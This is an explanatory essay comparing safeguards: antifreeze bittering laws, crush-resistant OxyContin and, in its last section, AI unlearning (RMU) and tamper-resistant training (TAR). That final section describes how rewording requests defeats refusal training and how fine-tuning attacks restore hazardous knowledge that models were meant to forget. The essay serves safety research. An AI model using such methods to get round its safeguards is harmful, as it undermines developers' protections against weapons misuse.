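Jeffrey Bye, a vice president of the antifreeze maker Prestone, told senators in July 2005 why the industry supported a federal law on bittering agents in antifreeze. Three states had passed laws and at least eight more were considering them, each with slightly different terms. Prestone shipped to retailers such as Wal-Mart, whose 37 distribution centers supplied more than 3,000 stores, and it could not control which bottle went to which state. A federal law would let it sell one formula. The bill would also protect antifreeze makers from lawsuits over the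 bittering agent. Bye said his company knew about cooling systems but had no expertise in whether bittering agents worked, so the industry's support isn't evidence that they do.

The federal bill would have required 30 to 50 ppm of denatonium benzoate in antifreeze containing more than 10 percent ethylene glycol. A Senate committee approved its version, and in July 2006 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved another by 30 votes to 15. Fifteen Democrats on the committee wrote in dissent that nobody had shown the additive to be effective or safe for groundwater, and that the bill would override state laws and protect manufacturers even if their own negligence caused a spill. Environmental groups and water utilities also opposed the legal protection, and Consumers Union joined them in December (*CU urges Congress to oppose the Antifreeze Bittering Act of 2005*, 2006). Congress never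 passed the bill.

The campaign continued in the states, and seventeen had laws by 2012. Enforcement was modest. In Washington State, for example, it falls to the officials who check shop scales and fuel pumps (Washington State Legislature, 2011). The state exempts containers of 55 gallons or more and antifreeze already in a car that is for sale. Massachusetts also covered only retail containers at first, but it later extended its law to the large containers that repair shops use, according to MSPCA-Angell's *Wholesale Bittering Agent and Antifreeze Law* (2012).

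In December 2012 manufacturers agreed to add a bittering agent to all antifreeze for the US consumer market. The Humane Society Legislative Fund announced the agreement in *Antifreeze and Engine Coolant Being Bittered Nationwide* (2012), jointly with the trade association that had dismissed the idea eight years earlier. The agreement was voluntary, so the campaigners got most of what the federal bill would have required without giving the industry federal protection from lawsuits.

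### What poison centers recorded

Three groups of researchers had data that could show whether the laws reduced poisonings, and none found that they did. Mullins and Horowitz (2004), in *Was it necessary to add bitrex (denatonium benzoate) to automotive products?*, reviewed Oregon's poison center records from 1987 through 2003. The center recorded 332 antifreeze exposures and 117 washer fluid exposures in children under six, and the annual number did not change after 1995.

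No child in Oregon died or suffered a major effect, before or after the law. Doctors gave ten children ethanol, an older antidote, as a precaution while they waited for test results. Nine had no detectable poison in their blood, and the tenth had too little to be harmful. Mullins and Horowitz also checked coroners' reports for 1994 to 1997 and found no deaths that the poison center had missed. They concluded that the law had been unnecessary because these accidents hadn't been causing measurable harm.

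National Capital Poison Center's *Taste changes don't stop poisonings* summarizes two studies of national records. In one, researchers compared 232 cases in which children under five swallowed antifreeze in California or Oregon after the laws took effect with 6,218 cases from places or times without such a law. Children in the two groups swallowed similar amounts and were equally likely to need hospital admission, intensive care or dialysis. No child in either group died.

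Researchers used the same approach to compare 130 suicide attempts under bittering laws with 3,493 others, and again found no significant difference in the amount people drank, the treatment they needed or the medical outcome. The laws had not reduced the number of attempts either.

Jobson and colleagues analyzed all 45,097 ethylene glycol exposures that US poison centers recorded from 2006 through 2013. They compared the 17 states that required a bittering agent in antifreeze with the other 33 and the District of Columbia, counting only cases in which someone swallowed the product. The states with laws did not have significantly lower rates of poisonings overall, accidental poisonings, accidental poisonings among young children, or deaths and major effects.

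Intentional poisonings were more common in the states with antifreeze laws, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). This is weak evidence that bittering made anything worse. Jobson and colleagues made at least five such comparisons, and with that many, one will quite often pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. States with these laws may also differ from the rest in ways that affect poisoning rates. For instance, antifreeze poisonings are more common in sparsely populated states.

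Another weakness of the national comparison is that several of the 17 states passed their laws partway through the period. Massachusetts's law, for example, took effect in January 2011. If the researchers counted cases from before a state's law as bittered, any real effect would look smaller.

### Why children's dislike of the taste may not matter

An unchanged number of calls to poison centers is not evidence against bittering, because a child has to taste antifreeze to discover that it is bitter, and a parent who sees this happen will probably call. A better test is whether children swallow less, and the comparison of 232 and 6,218 cases found that they don't. But the amounts are often guesses by a parent who didn't see what happened.

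Many children probably stop after a mouthful of ordinary antifreeze too. The Oregon blood tests fit this explanation, and so does Procter & Gamble's finding that swallows of more than an ounce were rare. A bittering agent can help only the few children who would otherwise keep drinking. The taste tests measured how much an average child drank from a cup an adult offered, so they provide little evidence about those few.

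A few children keep drinking despite the taste. The National Capital Poison Center describes a 4-year-old girl who swallowed an apparently lethal amount of antifreeze that contained a high concentration of Bitrex. She was drowsy and limp within an hour. Doctors treated her with an antidote, and she had fully recovered nine days later.

A child who stops at once may still have swallowed too much of a very toxic product. Jacqueline Elder of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told senators that bittering agents are unsuitable for anything that can seriously injure or kill in one or two swallows. They are best for products that are harmless in one to three mouthfuls but dangerous in larger amounts. By this standard, antifreeze is clearly too toxic for a cat and close to the limit for a small child, though the national association of poison centers did recommend bittering it after reviewing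 3.8 million child poisonings.

Most people who die from antifreeze drank it on purpose. Of the 154 deaths in Jobson and colleagues' data, 144 followed intentional poisoning and 10 were accidents. Somebody who has decided to die may well put up with a terrible taste. Bittering could therefore prevent few human deaths even if it stopped every accident, though this is not a failure of its original purpose, which was mainly to protect children and pets.

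### How much the studies could have detected

The study of young children was too small to detect a change in serious cases. Suppose that 1 percent of children who swallow ordinary antifreeze become seriously ill. If bittering made no difference, the expected number of serious cases among the 232 children would be:

232 × 0.01 ≈ 2.3

If bittering halved the risk, the expected number of serious cases would be about 1.2. Researchers can't distinguish a halving from no effect with this sample. They would see no serious cases about 10 percent of the time if the additive were useless, and about 31 percent of the time if it halved the risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving, they would have needed roughly 3,000 cases under bittering laws, about 13 times as many as they had.

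The assumed rate of 1 percent is, if anything, too high. Oregon had no serious cases among 332 young children, which would happen less than 4 percent of the time if the true rate were 1 percent. The national rate was higher, at about 1.5 percent: 49 of the 3,338 accidental cases among people under 18 with a known outcome ended in death or a major effect. But those cases include teenagers, and poison centers probably follow up worrying cases more carefully than trivial ones, which would inflate the rate. Researchers would need more cases if the true rate is lower than 1 percent.

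The evidence on suicide attempts is much stronger, although that study had even fewer bittered cases. Nearly a quarter of intentional poisonings in the national data led to death or a major effect. At that rate, 130 people would have about 31 serious cases if bittering did nothing and about 15 if it halved the risk. Researchers would have had a better than 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Bittering therefore probably doesn't have a large effect on how badly suicidal adults are hurt, but it might still prevent some serious injuries to children.

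However, there are few such injuries to prevent. The 49 cases occurred over eight years, or about six a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the federal bill would cost industry at most $6 million a year. If bittering prevented three serious cases a year, preventing each one would cost up to $2 million. Some people would consider that a reasonable price for saving a child from kidney failure, but it is much more than "pennies per gallon" suggests.

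The poison center figures may be too low, because a child who dies before anyone calls a poison center might not appear in them. The mayor of Albuquerque told the Senate that antifreeze had killed three children in New Mexico in recent years, whereas national poison center records showed no deaths of children under 12 from 1985 through 2002. But Mullins and Horowitz looked for missed deaths in Oregon and found none.

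Supporters had a better argument about the state comparisons. Sara Amundson of the Doris Day Animal League pointed out that cars from other states could leak untreated antifreeze in California. Old bottles also stay in garages for years after a law takes effect. If half the antifreeze people swallowed in a state that required bittering was still untreated, an additive that halved the risk would appear to reduce it by only a quarter. This could hide a moderate benefit, but it isn't evidence of one. A Bitrex marketing page says the product has saved "countless young children", but the statistics excerpted above don't support that claim.

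### Dogs and cats

The case for bittering may be stronger for pets because many more of them die. Washington State University's veterinary college estimated that about 10,000 dogs and cats are exposed to antifreeze each year. Thirteen California clinics reported 136 cases in 2001, 107 of them fatal. If bittering cost $6 million a year and prevented all 10,000 exposures, it would cost about $600 per animal, roughly what a veterinarian charged to treat one. If it prevented a tenth of them, it would cost $6,000 per animal.

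Nobody seems to know how many animal poisonings bittering agents prevent. The Animal Poison Control Center said in 2004 that it knew of no well-controlled published research showing that they consistently protect dogs. Some years later, the veterinary news outlet VIN News Service found no reports on how the state laws had affected animals. Jobson and colleagues write that bittering failed to reduce animal poisonings in Oregon and California, but the three studies they cite are all of human patients.

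Animals may not react to denatonium benzoate as people do. The House dissent quotes a scientific review that found coyotes, close relatives of dogs, to be "markedly insensitive" to it. But California officials reported that dogs grimaced, gagged and even vomited after tasting products that contained it. A cat may walk through a puddle of antifreeze and then lick its paws. A teaspoon can kill a cat, so the bitter taste has to put it off almost at once.

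Researchers have looked for something that tastes worse to dogs. *Bitter taste sensitivity in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)* identifies cucurbitacin B, a bitter compound from pumpkins and gourds, as a potent trigger of one of the dog's taste receptors, but it is toxic to humans. A usable bittering agent also has to be cheap and stable, and it must not linger in the environment or stop the product from working properly.

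### Side effects and a less poisonous antifreeze

Denatonium benzoate does little harm to antifreeze as a product. It added less than 3 cents to the cost of a gallon that sold for about $4 to $6, and storage cost another $50,000 to $70,000 per factory. Prestone found no damage to cooling systems in its tests.

The bittering agent's effect on water was more controversial. A study for the industry's trade association concluded that the agent does not stick to soil and could build up in groundwater until wells tasted bitter. California officials concluded that it breaks down readily and that treatment plants can remove it. The US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress in 2006 that it didn't have enough information to assess the effect thoroughly. Antifreeze makers cited the trade association's study when they opposed bittering and asked for legal protection when they later supported it,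 so their concern about liability was probably genuine.

A bittering agent could also make people careless. The Animal Poison Control Center worried that pet owners would have a false sense of security, and the National Capital Poison Center warns that users may relax their normal precautions. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured whether it happens.

Manufacturers could instead replace ethylene glycol with propylene glycol, which also works as antifreeze and is mild enough to be a common food additive. The smallest fatal dose of propylene glycol for an adult is probably more than 32 ounces, compared with about 4 ounces of ethylene glycol. In 2001 propylene glycol antifreeze cost about $4.50 to $7 a gallon in California, slightly more than the ordinary kind, but it had only about 5 percent of the market. In Austria and Switzerland, it was the only antifreeze shops sold.

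California's officials agreed that propylene glycol would give the greatest protection. They recommended bittering anyway, because switching to propylene glycol would have caused practical problems. The state used about 20 million gallons of antifreeze a year, equal to roughly 40 percent of US propylene glycol production, and recyclers would have had to keep the two kinds apart. Bittering required no such changes. Jobson and colleagues, who had seen that the state laws seemed to achieve little, recommended replacing ethylene glycol.

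### Batteries, detergents and baits

Manufacturers now put bittering agents in many other products, including detergents, weed killers and the coatings of some batteries and Nintendo Switch game cards. They may work better in some of these products than in antifreeze. A coin battery is dangerous mainly if a child swallows it, so a coating that makes the child spit it out at once could prevent the injury. With a laundry capsule, the child has to let go before the film breaks and releases the concentrated detergent. The National Capital Poison Center says there is no published evidence that bittering agents reduce the number or severity of poisonings from any product.

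A bitter taste can also inconvenience legitimate users. Some makers of gas dusters, the cans of compressed gas used to clean keyboards, add a bittering agent to discourage people from inhaling the gas. The agent leaves a residue on the keyboard, which can get onto the user's fingers and then into their food.

A bittering agent in poisoned bait has to repel people without repelling the pest. In laboratory tests, rats and mice readily ate bait containing 10 ppm of denatonium benzoate, which people find extremely bitter at that concentration. Flies may be more difficult. Some commercial fly baits contain 20 or 100 ppm to deter humans, and *Strain variation in feeding response of house flies* (Gunathunga, King and Burgess, 2025) found that flies from different Florida dairy farms responded differently to the additive.

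## Opioid tablets made harder to crush

A toddler who spits out bitter antifreeze is unlikely to look for another poison, but someone addicted to a drug may well look for another drug if the first becomes harder to misuse. Many Americans seem to have done so after 2010, when the manufacturer of the painkiller OxyContin made its tablets harder to crush. The evidence is unusually good because economists have estimated how the change affected deaths from other drugs.

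### Why Purdue and the FDA wanted a new tablet

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, contains oxycodone, an opioid like morphine and heroin. Each tablet holds a large dose and, if left intact, releases it over 12 hours. People who crushed a tablet got the full dose at once, which increased the risk of addiction and fatal overdose. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at first expected the slow release to make the drug less attractive to misusers (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018, *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*).

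In April 2010 the FDA approved a version of OxyContin with an added polymer that makes the tablet harder and turns it into a gel when wet. Patients who swallow it whole absorb the drug as they did before. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that Purdue stopped shipping the old tablets on August 5, 2010 and began shipping only the new ones four days later. The company gave no public notice and kept the price the same. Because the change was abrupt and nationwide, researchers can more easily separate its effects from slower trends.

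The FDA hoped that such tablets would reduce prescription drug abuse while still letting patients in pain get treatment. Purdue also gained commercially. The patent on the original tablet was just expiring when the FDA decided on April 16, 2013 that other companies could no longer use that tablet as the model for generic copies, as Citeline's *OxyContin's Abuse-Deterrent Claims Strong, But Stronger Claims Possible* reports.

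*Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (Wolfe, 2020) quotes a 2009 memo in which the FDA accepted that the new tablet would not protect anyone who swallowed too many whole. The FDA's outside advisers wanted a study of how the tablet affected abuse in the community, and the FDA made one a condition of approval.

### Less OxyContin, more heroin

In a national household survey, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after changing little for a decade.

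Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis asked people in treatment who had misused OxyContin how they responded to the new tablet. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of this group had switched to heroin. Only 3 percent said they had stopped abusing drugs. The sample was small, though Alpert and colleagues report it as 153 people and Evans and colleagues as 244. People in treatment also tend to have more serious drug problems than most misusers, so these percentages probably don't apply to all misusers.

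Alpert and colleagues compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse. Before 2010, the share of people who misused the drug in a year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. The researchers had to assume that, without the new tablet, the differences between states would have continued along the same trends. Nobody can check this directly, but the earlier data support it. Before 2010, heroin death rates were almost unrelated to OxyContin misuse, with a correlation of 0.019, and they followed nearly identical trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states.

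After the change, OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common and rose slightly where it had been rarest. Heroin deaths began to diverge in 2011. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse meant about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. For a state with Rhode Island's rate of misuse rather than Illinois's, this implies an additional increase of:

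(1.15 − 0.26) × 2.5 ≈ 2.2 deaths per 100,000

The average heroin death rate before the change was only about 1.1 per 100,000, so the effect was very large.

Alpert and colleagues also calculated that the new tablet caused as much as 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less reliable because it relies on a comparison with a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, which required them to extrapolate beyond the range of their data.

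Evans and colleagues tested each possible date from 2009 to 2011, fitting one curve to the earlier data and another to the later data, to find when the trend changed most clearly. Prescriptions of oxycodone stopped rising in August 2010, the month of the switch, and heroin deaths turned upward in September. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracked showed a significant downward break at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely cause.

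They then divided the states into four groups by how much oxycodone and heroin people had used before the change, using heroin deaths to measure heroin use. Growth in heroin deaths accelerated most in states where use of both had been high. The monthly death rate there was rising fast enough to double in about a year and a half. Attributing this to the tablet requires assuming that no other event in the late summer of 2010 affected the same states in the same way.

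### Other reasons for the rise in heroin deaths

Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids freely, is probably the most serious rival explanation. A quarter of US oxycodone shipments went to Florida in 2009, and people from other states traveled there to buy the drug. The state passed laws against these clinics in 2010 and 2011. But when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia, their estimate fell only from 2.5 to 2.2. Evans and colleagues found that between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths increased 4.5-fold in states whose residents probably used the Florida clinics and 3.5-fold in the other states. The crackdown may have added to the rise, but it can't explain most of the increase.

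Heroin was also becoming cheaper and easier to buy. Mexican suppliers had expanded into suburbs and rural areas, and the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from over $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 in 2012. Heroin deaths had risen slightly since 2007, and some researchers argue that heroin use began to increase too early for the new tablet to be the main cause. However, a gradual spread doesn't explain a sharp turn in one month, and heroin prices didn't fall faster in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. Cheap heroin probably helps to explain why the new tablet had such deadly results, because it gave people something to switch to.

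Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, makes the later figures hard to interpret. Dealers increasingly mixed it into heroin from 2013, so Evans and colleagues ended their main comparison of states in 2012. According to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020), heroin deaths reached almost 15,000 in 2018, five times the 2010 figure. Fentanyl can't have caused the turn in 2010, but it must account for some of the later deaths, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the reformulated tablet.

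Alpert and colleagues found that neither the recession nor state databases that track prescriptions explained the pattern, and that cocaine deaths did not follow it. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Both studies compare states and dates rather than following individuals, so they can't show that the people who died from heroin had previously used OxyContin, although the answers from people in treatment make this plausible.

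### Misuse of one product and total harm

Neither study found that the new tablet reduced total deaths. Alpert and colleagues saw signs that deaths from drugs like oxycodone had fallen and that fentanyl deaths had risen. They concluded that the switch to other drugs had completely undone the benefits. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because their estimates for all overdoses pointed to a small increase but were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase or decrease.

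Evans and colleagues could not reject the possibility that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the tablet prevented, though they similarly write in their summary that this happened. After the change, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly in states where people used a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, but not in states where people used a lot of both. This suggests that the new tablet could save lives where heroin was hard to find, though the pattern is less clear when the data include 2013 and 2014.

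The danger of the substitute matters as much as the number of people who switch. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a painkiller until its maker alters it, and that they all then either quit drugs or switch to heroin. Before the change, about 1.5 of them would die each year. If 300 switch to heroin, the expected number of deaths is the same:

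300 × 0.005 = 1.5

If more than 30 percent switch to heroin, deaths rise even though nobody misuses the altered product any more. In the treatment survey, 70 percent of those who replaced OxyContin with another drug chose heroin. These respondents were probably already at higher risk than the average painkiller user, so their break-even point would be higher than 30 percent, but the calculation shows how easily switching can cancel the benefit.

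A safeguard can therefore reduce misuse of the altered product without reducing total harm when a more harmful substitute is available. Similarly, some drinkers turned to more dangerous alcohol during Prohibition.

The new tablet may have done better on measures other than deaths. About ten times as many people misused painkillers as used heroin, and only a small minority switched to heroin in any given year. Evans and colleagues therefore think the total number of people misusing opioids probably fell. Fewer new users would eventually mean fewer deaths, but by their rough calculation the tablet might prevent only 120 deaths a year in the long run. Alpert and colleagues are more hopeful about countries where opioid misuse is only beginning, since fewer people there would already be addicted and ready to switch.

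### What the FDA made of the required studies

Purdue carried out four studies for the FDA, which put them before its outside advisers in September 2020, ten years after the tablet went on sale. The Hospitalist (2020) gives their sizes and results:

| Data | Result after the change | FDA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 66,897 assessments of people with drug problems | Injecting and snorting OxyContin fell by up to 52 percent relative to other opioids | Good evidence on injecting and snorting, but not on overall abuse |
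| 308,465 calls to poison centers | Calls about intentional OxyContin exposures fell by up to 28 percent | Broader trends may explain the fall |
| 63,528 people entering treatment | OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27 percent relative to other opioids | Mixed results |
| Insurance records of 297,836 people who received OxyContin and 659,673 who received another opioid | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | No demonstrated reduction in overdoses |

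The first three studies measured abuse of OxyContin itself, so someone who switched to heroin would have counted as a success. Only the fourth could show whether overdoses fell, and it covered people who had been prescribed opioids, not those who bought them on the street.

The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced abuse by injection or snorting. Only two thought it had reduced overall abuse, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. Even among those who voted yes on the first question, few rated the evidence better than moderate. Jon Zibbell, who voted no, complained that researchers had had years to do much better studies.

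FDA reviewers similarly found it "unclear" whether the new tablet had reduced overdoses or benefited public health overall, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Reformulated OxyContin Fails to Show Less Abuse 10 Years After FDA Approval* (2021). Purdue replied that overdoses had fallen among patients who received OxyContin and no other opioid. Bloomberg News reports that FDA staff accepted this but noted that few patients used OxyContin alone.

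The FDA still supports these products. Its *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* describes them as a step toward reducing abuse but warns that they are not "abuse- or addiction-proof". That description fits the OxyContin evidence, though less abuse of one drug doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

### What it cost patients

The new OxyContin tablet relieved pain as well as the old one and initially cost the same. The main cost to legitimate users came later, when the FDA's 2013 decision protected Purdue from generic copies of the original. Generic competition usually lowers drug prices, so patients and insurers probably paid more than they would have otherwise. Other abuse-deterrent opioids had the same problem. When federal health insurance officials analyzed the long-acting ones on sale, the FDA noted that all were brand-name products and that no generic had approved abuse-deterrent labeling.

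According to Wolfe, abuse-deterrent versions made up 2.2 percent of opioid prescriptions at their peak in 2011 and 1.8 percent in 2019. The rest were for ordinary opioids, so people who gave up OxyContin could also switch to other prescription drugs.

The term "abuse-deterrent" may have misled prescribers. In a survey of 320 doctors, dentists and other prescribers, nearly half wrongly believed that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive or that studies had proved they reduced abuse by swallowing. Only a third knew that they are just as addictive as other opioids. Some of the FDA's advisers wanted to use "crush-resistant" instead, which describes the polymer's effect on the tablet without implying any effect on the person taking it.

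## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training in finished models

When Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush, it left the drug inside the tablet unchanged. Many safeguards on AI models similarly leave hazardous knowledge in the finished model but make it harder to reach. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. People who only ask the model questions may not be able to tell whether the knowledge is gone or just harder to reach, but the difference matters once they can download the model and retrain it.

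The most common safeguard is refusal training. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, or train it to give answers that human raters prefer. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) explains that such training mainly suppresses an ability without removing it, so someone who words a request cleverly may still get an answer. If unlearning succeeded, rewording the request wouldn't help, because the model would no longer have the ability.

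Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to help with biological weapons. Refusal training makes the model decline to help, while successful unlearning makes it give wrong answers or nonsense. Tamper-resistant training protects either safeguard against later fine-tuning, so the model should still fail to help even after somebody retrains it on biology texts.

In 2024, two overlapping groups of researchers published RMU, a method for unlearning, and TAR, a method for tamper resistance. Later studies have used both as baselines and found serious weaknesses in them.

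### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text produces activations that later layers can't use, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activations as before.

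The developer first collects examples of both kinds of text. Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the software site GitHub as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. The developer also keeps an untouched copy of the model for comparison and picks a random direction, *u*, which stays the same throughout training. The training then minimizes a total of two penalties:

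forget loss = average of ‖new activations − *c* × *u*‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The developer chooses *c*, which sets how far to push the hazardous activations, and *α*, which sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

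Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If a token in a hazardous text has the activations (1, 2) and *c* × *u* is (6, 8), the forget loss for that token starts at:

(1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61

Training reduces this penalty by moving the activations towards (6, 8), whatever the token means. In a Wikipedia article, the retain loss penalizes any movement away from the original values. The model can keep both penalties low because a token's activations also depend on the text around it.

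Li and colleagues found that unusually large activations in an early layer were hard for later layers to process. They needed to change the weights in only three layers, which saves memory and makes the method practical for larger models.

### What the WMDP questions measure

To test RMU, Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: about 1,270 on biosecurity, about 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

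A public benchmark containing real weapons instructions would help people trying to build weapons, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers helped check the rest against US export controls. The benchmark rests on the assumption that a model without this surrounding knowledge will also lack the dangerous details.

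Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, RMU reduced the biosecurity score from 63.7 to 31.2 percent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2. If the model picks at random whenever it doesn't know, the share of biosecurity questions it really knew fell from about half to 8 percent:

(63.7 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 0.52

(31.2 − 25) ÷ 75 ≈ 0.08

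RMU also brought two larger models close to the level of guessing. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell by only one or two points on all three models. Three older unlearning methods left more of the hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B and lowered its MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points.

The WMDP benchmark, like the taste tests of bitter orange juice, is only a proxy for real harm. A low score is evidence that a model can't readily answer questions about a hazardous subject. A high score is weaker evidence of danger because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps of making a weapon. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the knowledge is still in the weights or how much work it would take to restore it.

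Researchers still rely on WMDP scores to measure unlearning. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately and proposes a more selective version. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines erasing knowledge with refusing to answer, and measures the result by the share of correct answers on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. These methods let developers suppress a subject more precisely, but the results don't establish whether the model's knowledge of it has been removed.

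### Hidden or removed

To check for leftover knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated attack that searches for wording that gets a model to answer. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a powerful chip. The attack result rests on only one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question.

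Neither test involved retraining the model. Li and colleagues themselves suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. Most of what the model learned about biology may still be in the other layers, which now receive scrambled input. If so, someone who repaired those three layers could recover the knowledge without teaching it to the model again.

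In 2024, Deeb and Roger devised a direct test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They applied an unlearning method to a set of independent facts, such as the exact years of unrelated events, then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on the others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model's answers about the other facts improve, the information must still have been in its weights.

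Deeb and Roger found that the answers did improve. They tried several unlearning methods, and with each one the retrained model kept well over half its original accuracy on the facts it had not seen again. This held even when they applied the methods strongly enough to begin damaging the model. They concluded that existing unlearning was much closer to refusal training than to removing the knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues cite this work with several other studies in which supposedly unlearned knowledge came back.

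One of the four sets of facts, made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. A reviewer noticed that some names appeared twice with different dates, and after Deeb and Roger corrected this, retraining no longer brought the birthdays back. Unlearning apparently removed facts that the model had learned late and in isolation, but not facts from its original training. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is, since hazardous knowledge usually comes from pretraining.

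A model might also relearn a subject quickly because the related knowledge it still has narrows down what is missing. In some cases, whether the subject had been removed would then depend on how "removal" is defined. This explanation is unlikely for exact years, though, and it would not reassure a developer much, because quick relearning helps an attacker whatever the reason for it.

Hiding knowledge may still be enough for a closed model, which is the kind Li and colleagues had in mind. If the developer lets customers fine-tune their own versions, it can repeat the unlearning before deploying each one. The retraining results are therefore a weaker objection to using RMU in closed models than in open-weight models, where nobody can reapply the safeguard after release.

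### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method for open-weight models. It is rather like having government chemists try to make each batch of denatured alcohol drinkable again and adjust the formula whenever they succeed.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. A program then attacks a temporary copy by fine-tuning it on hazardous text for 64 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The program measures how well the safeguard survived, calculates which weight changes would have made the attack less successful, and applies those changes to the original model. It then discards the copy and repeats the process with a different attack. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

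Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would be extremely expensive. TAR uses an approximation, in which the program treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the correction it found for the attacked copy directly to the original. A second term keeps the model useful. For biosecurity and cybersecurity, the program minimized:

4 × loss after a simulated attack + 1 × loss on ordinary text

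The loss on ordinary text rises if the model gets worse at predicting that text or, as in RMU, if its activations drift from their earlier values.

The choice of the other loss was crucial. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They got better results by training the model so that the attacked copy spread its predictions as evenly as possible over many candidate next words. This eventually held back the simulated attacker through all 64 steps.

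They then tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other subjects. Most attacks lasted 500 steps. The table gives WMDP scores in pairs, and the second score in each pair is the average over all attacks.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2%, then 64.9% | 28.1%, then 35.2% |
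| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5%, then 46.0% | 28.4%, then 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5%, then 42.2% | 23.6%, then 28.6% |

In biosecurity, fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had suppressed:

(64.9 − 31.2) ÷ (70.5 − 31.2) ≈ 0.86

The same calculation for TAR gives about 0.17. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that attackers would not use a significant fraction of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch, since they could then build their own model without safeguards. An attack of 500 steps is far below that limit, so TAR's results show resistance to attacks that use little computing power but leave those that use more untested.

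TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of attack, the model with TAR still complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary version.

### What later tests found

Siddiqui and colleagues explain that a model trained against simulated attacks can be only as robust as those attacks are strong, and that small differences between the simulated attacks and a real one may be enough to defeat the model's defenses. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen signs of this when TAR gave uneven protection against some types of fine-tuning that differed from its training. They showed that adding more attacks to the training could patch particular weaknesses, and they expected later researchers to fix the rest easily.

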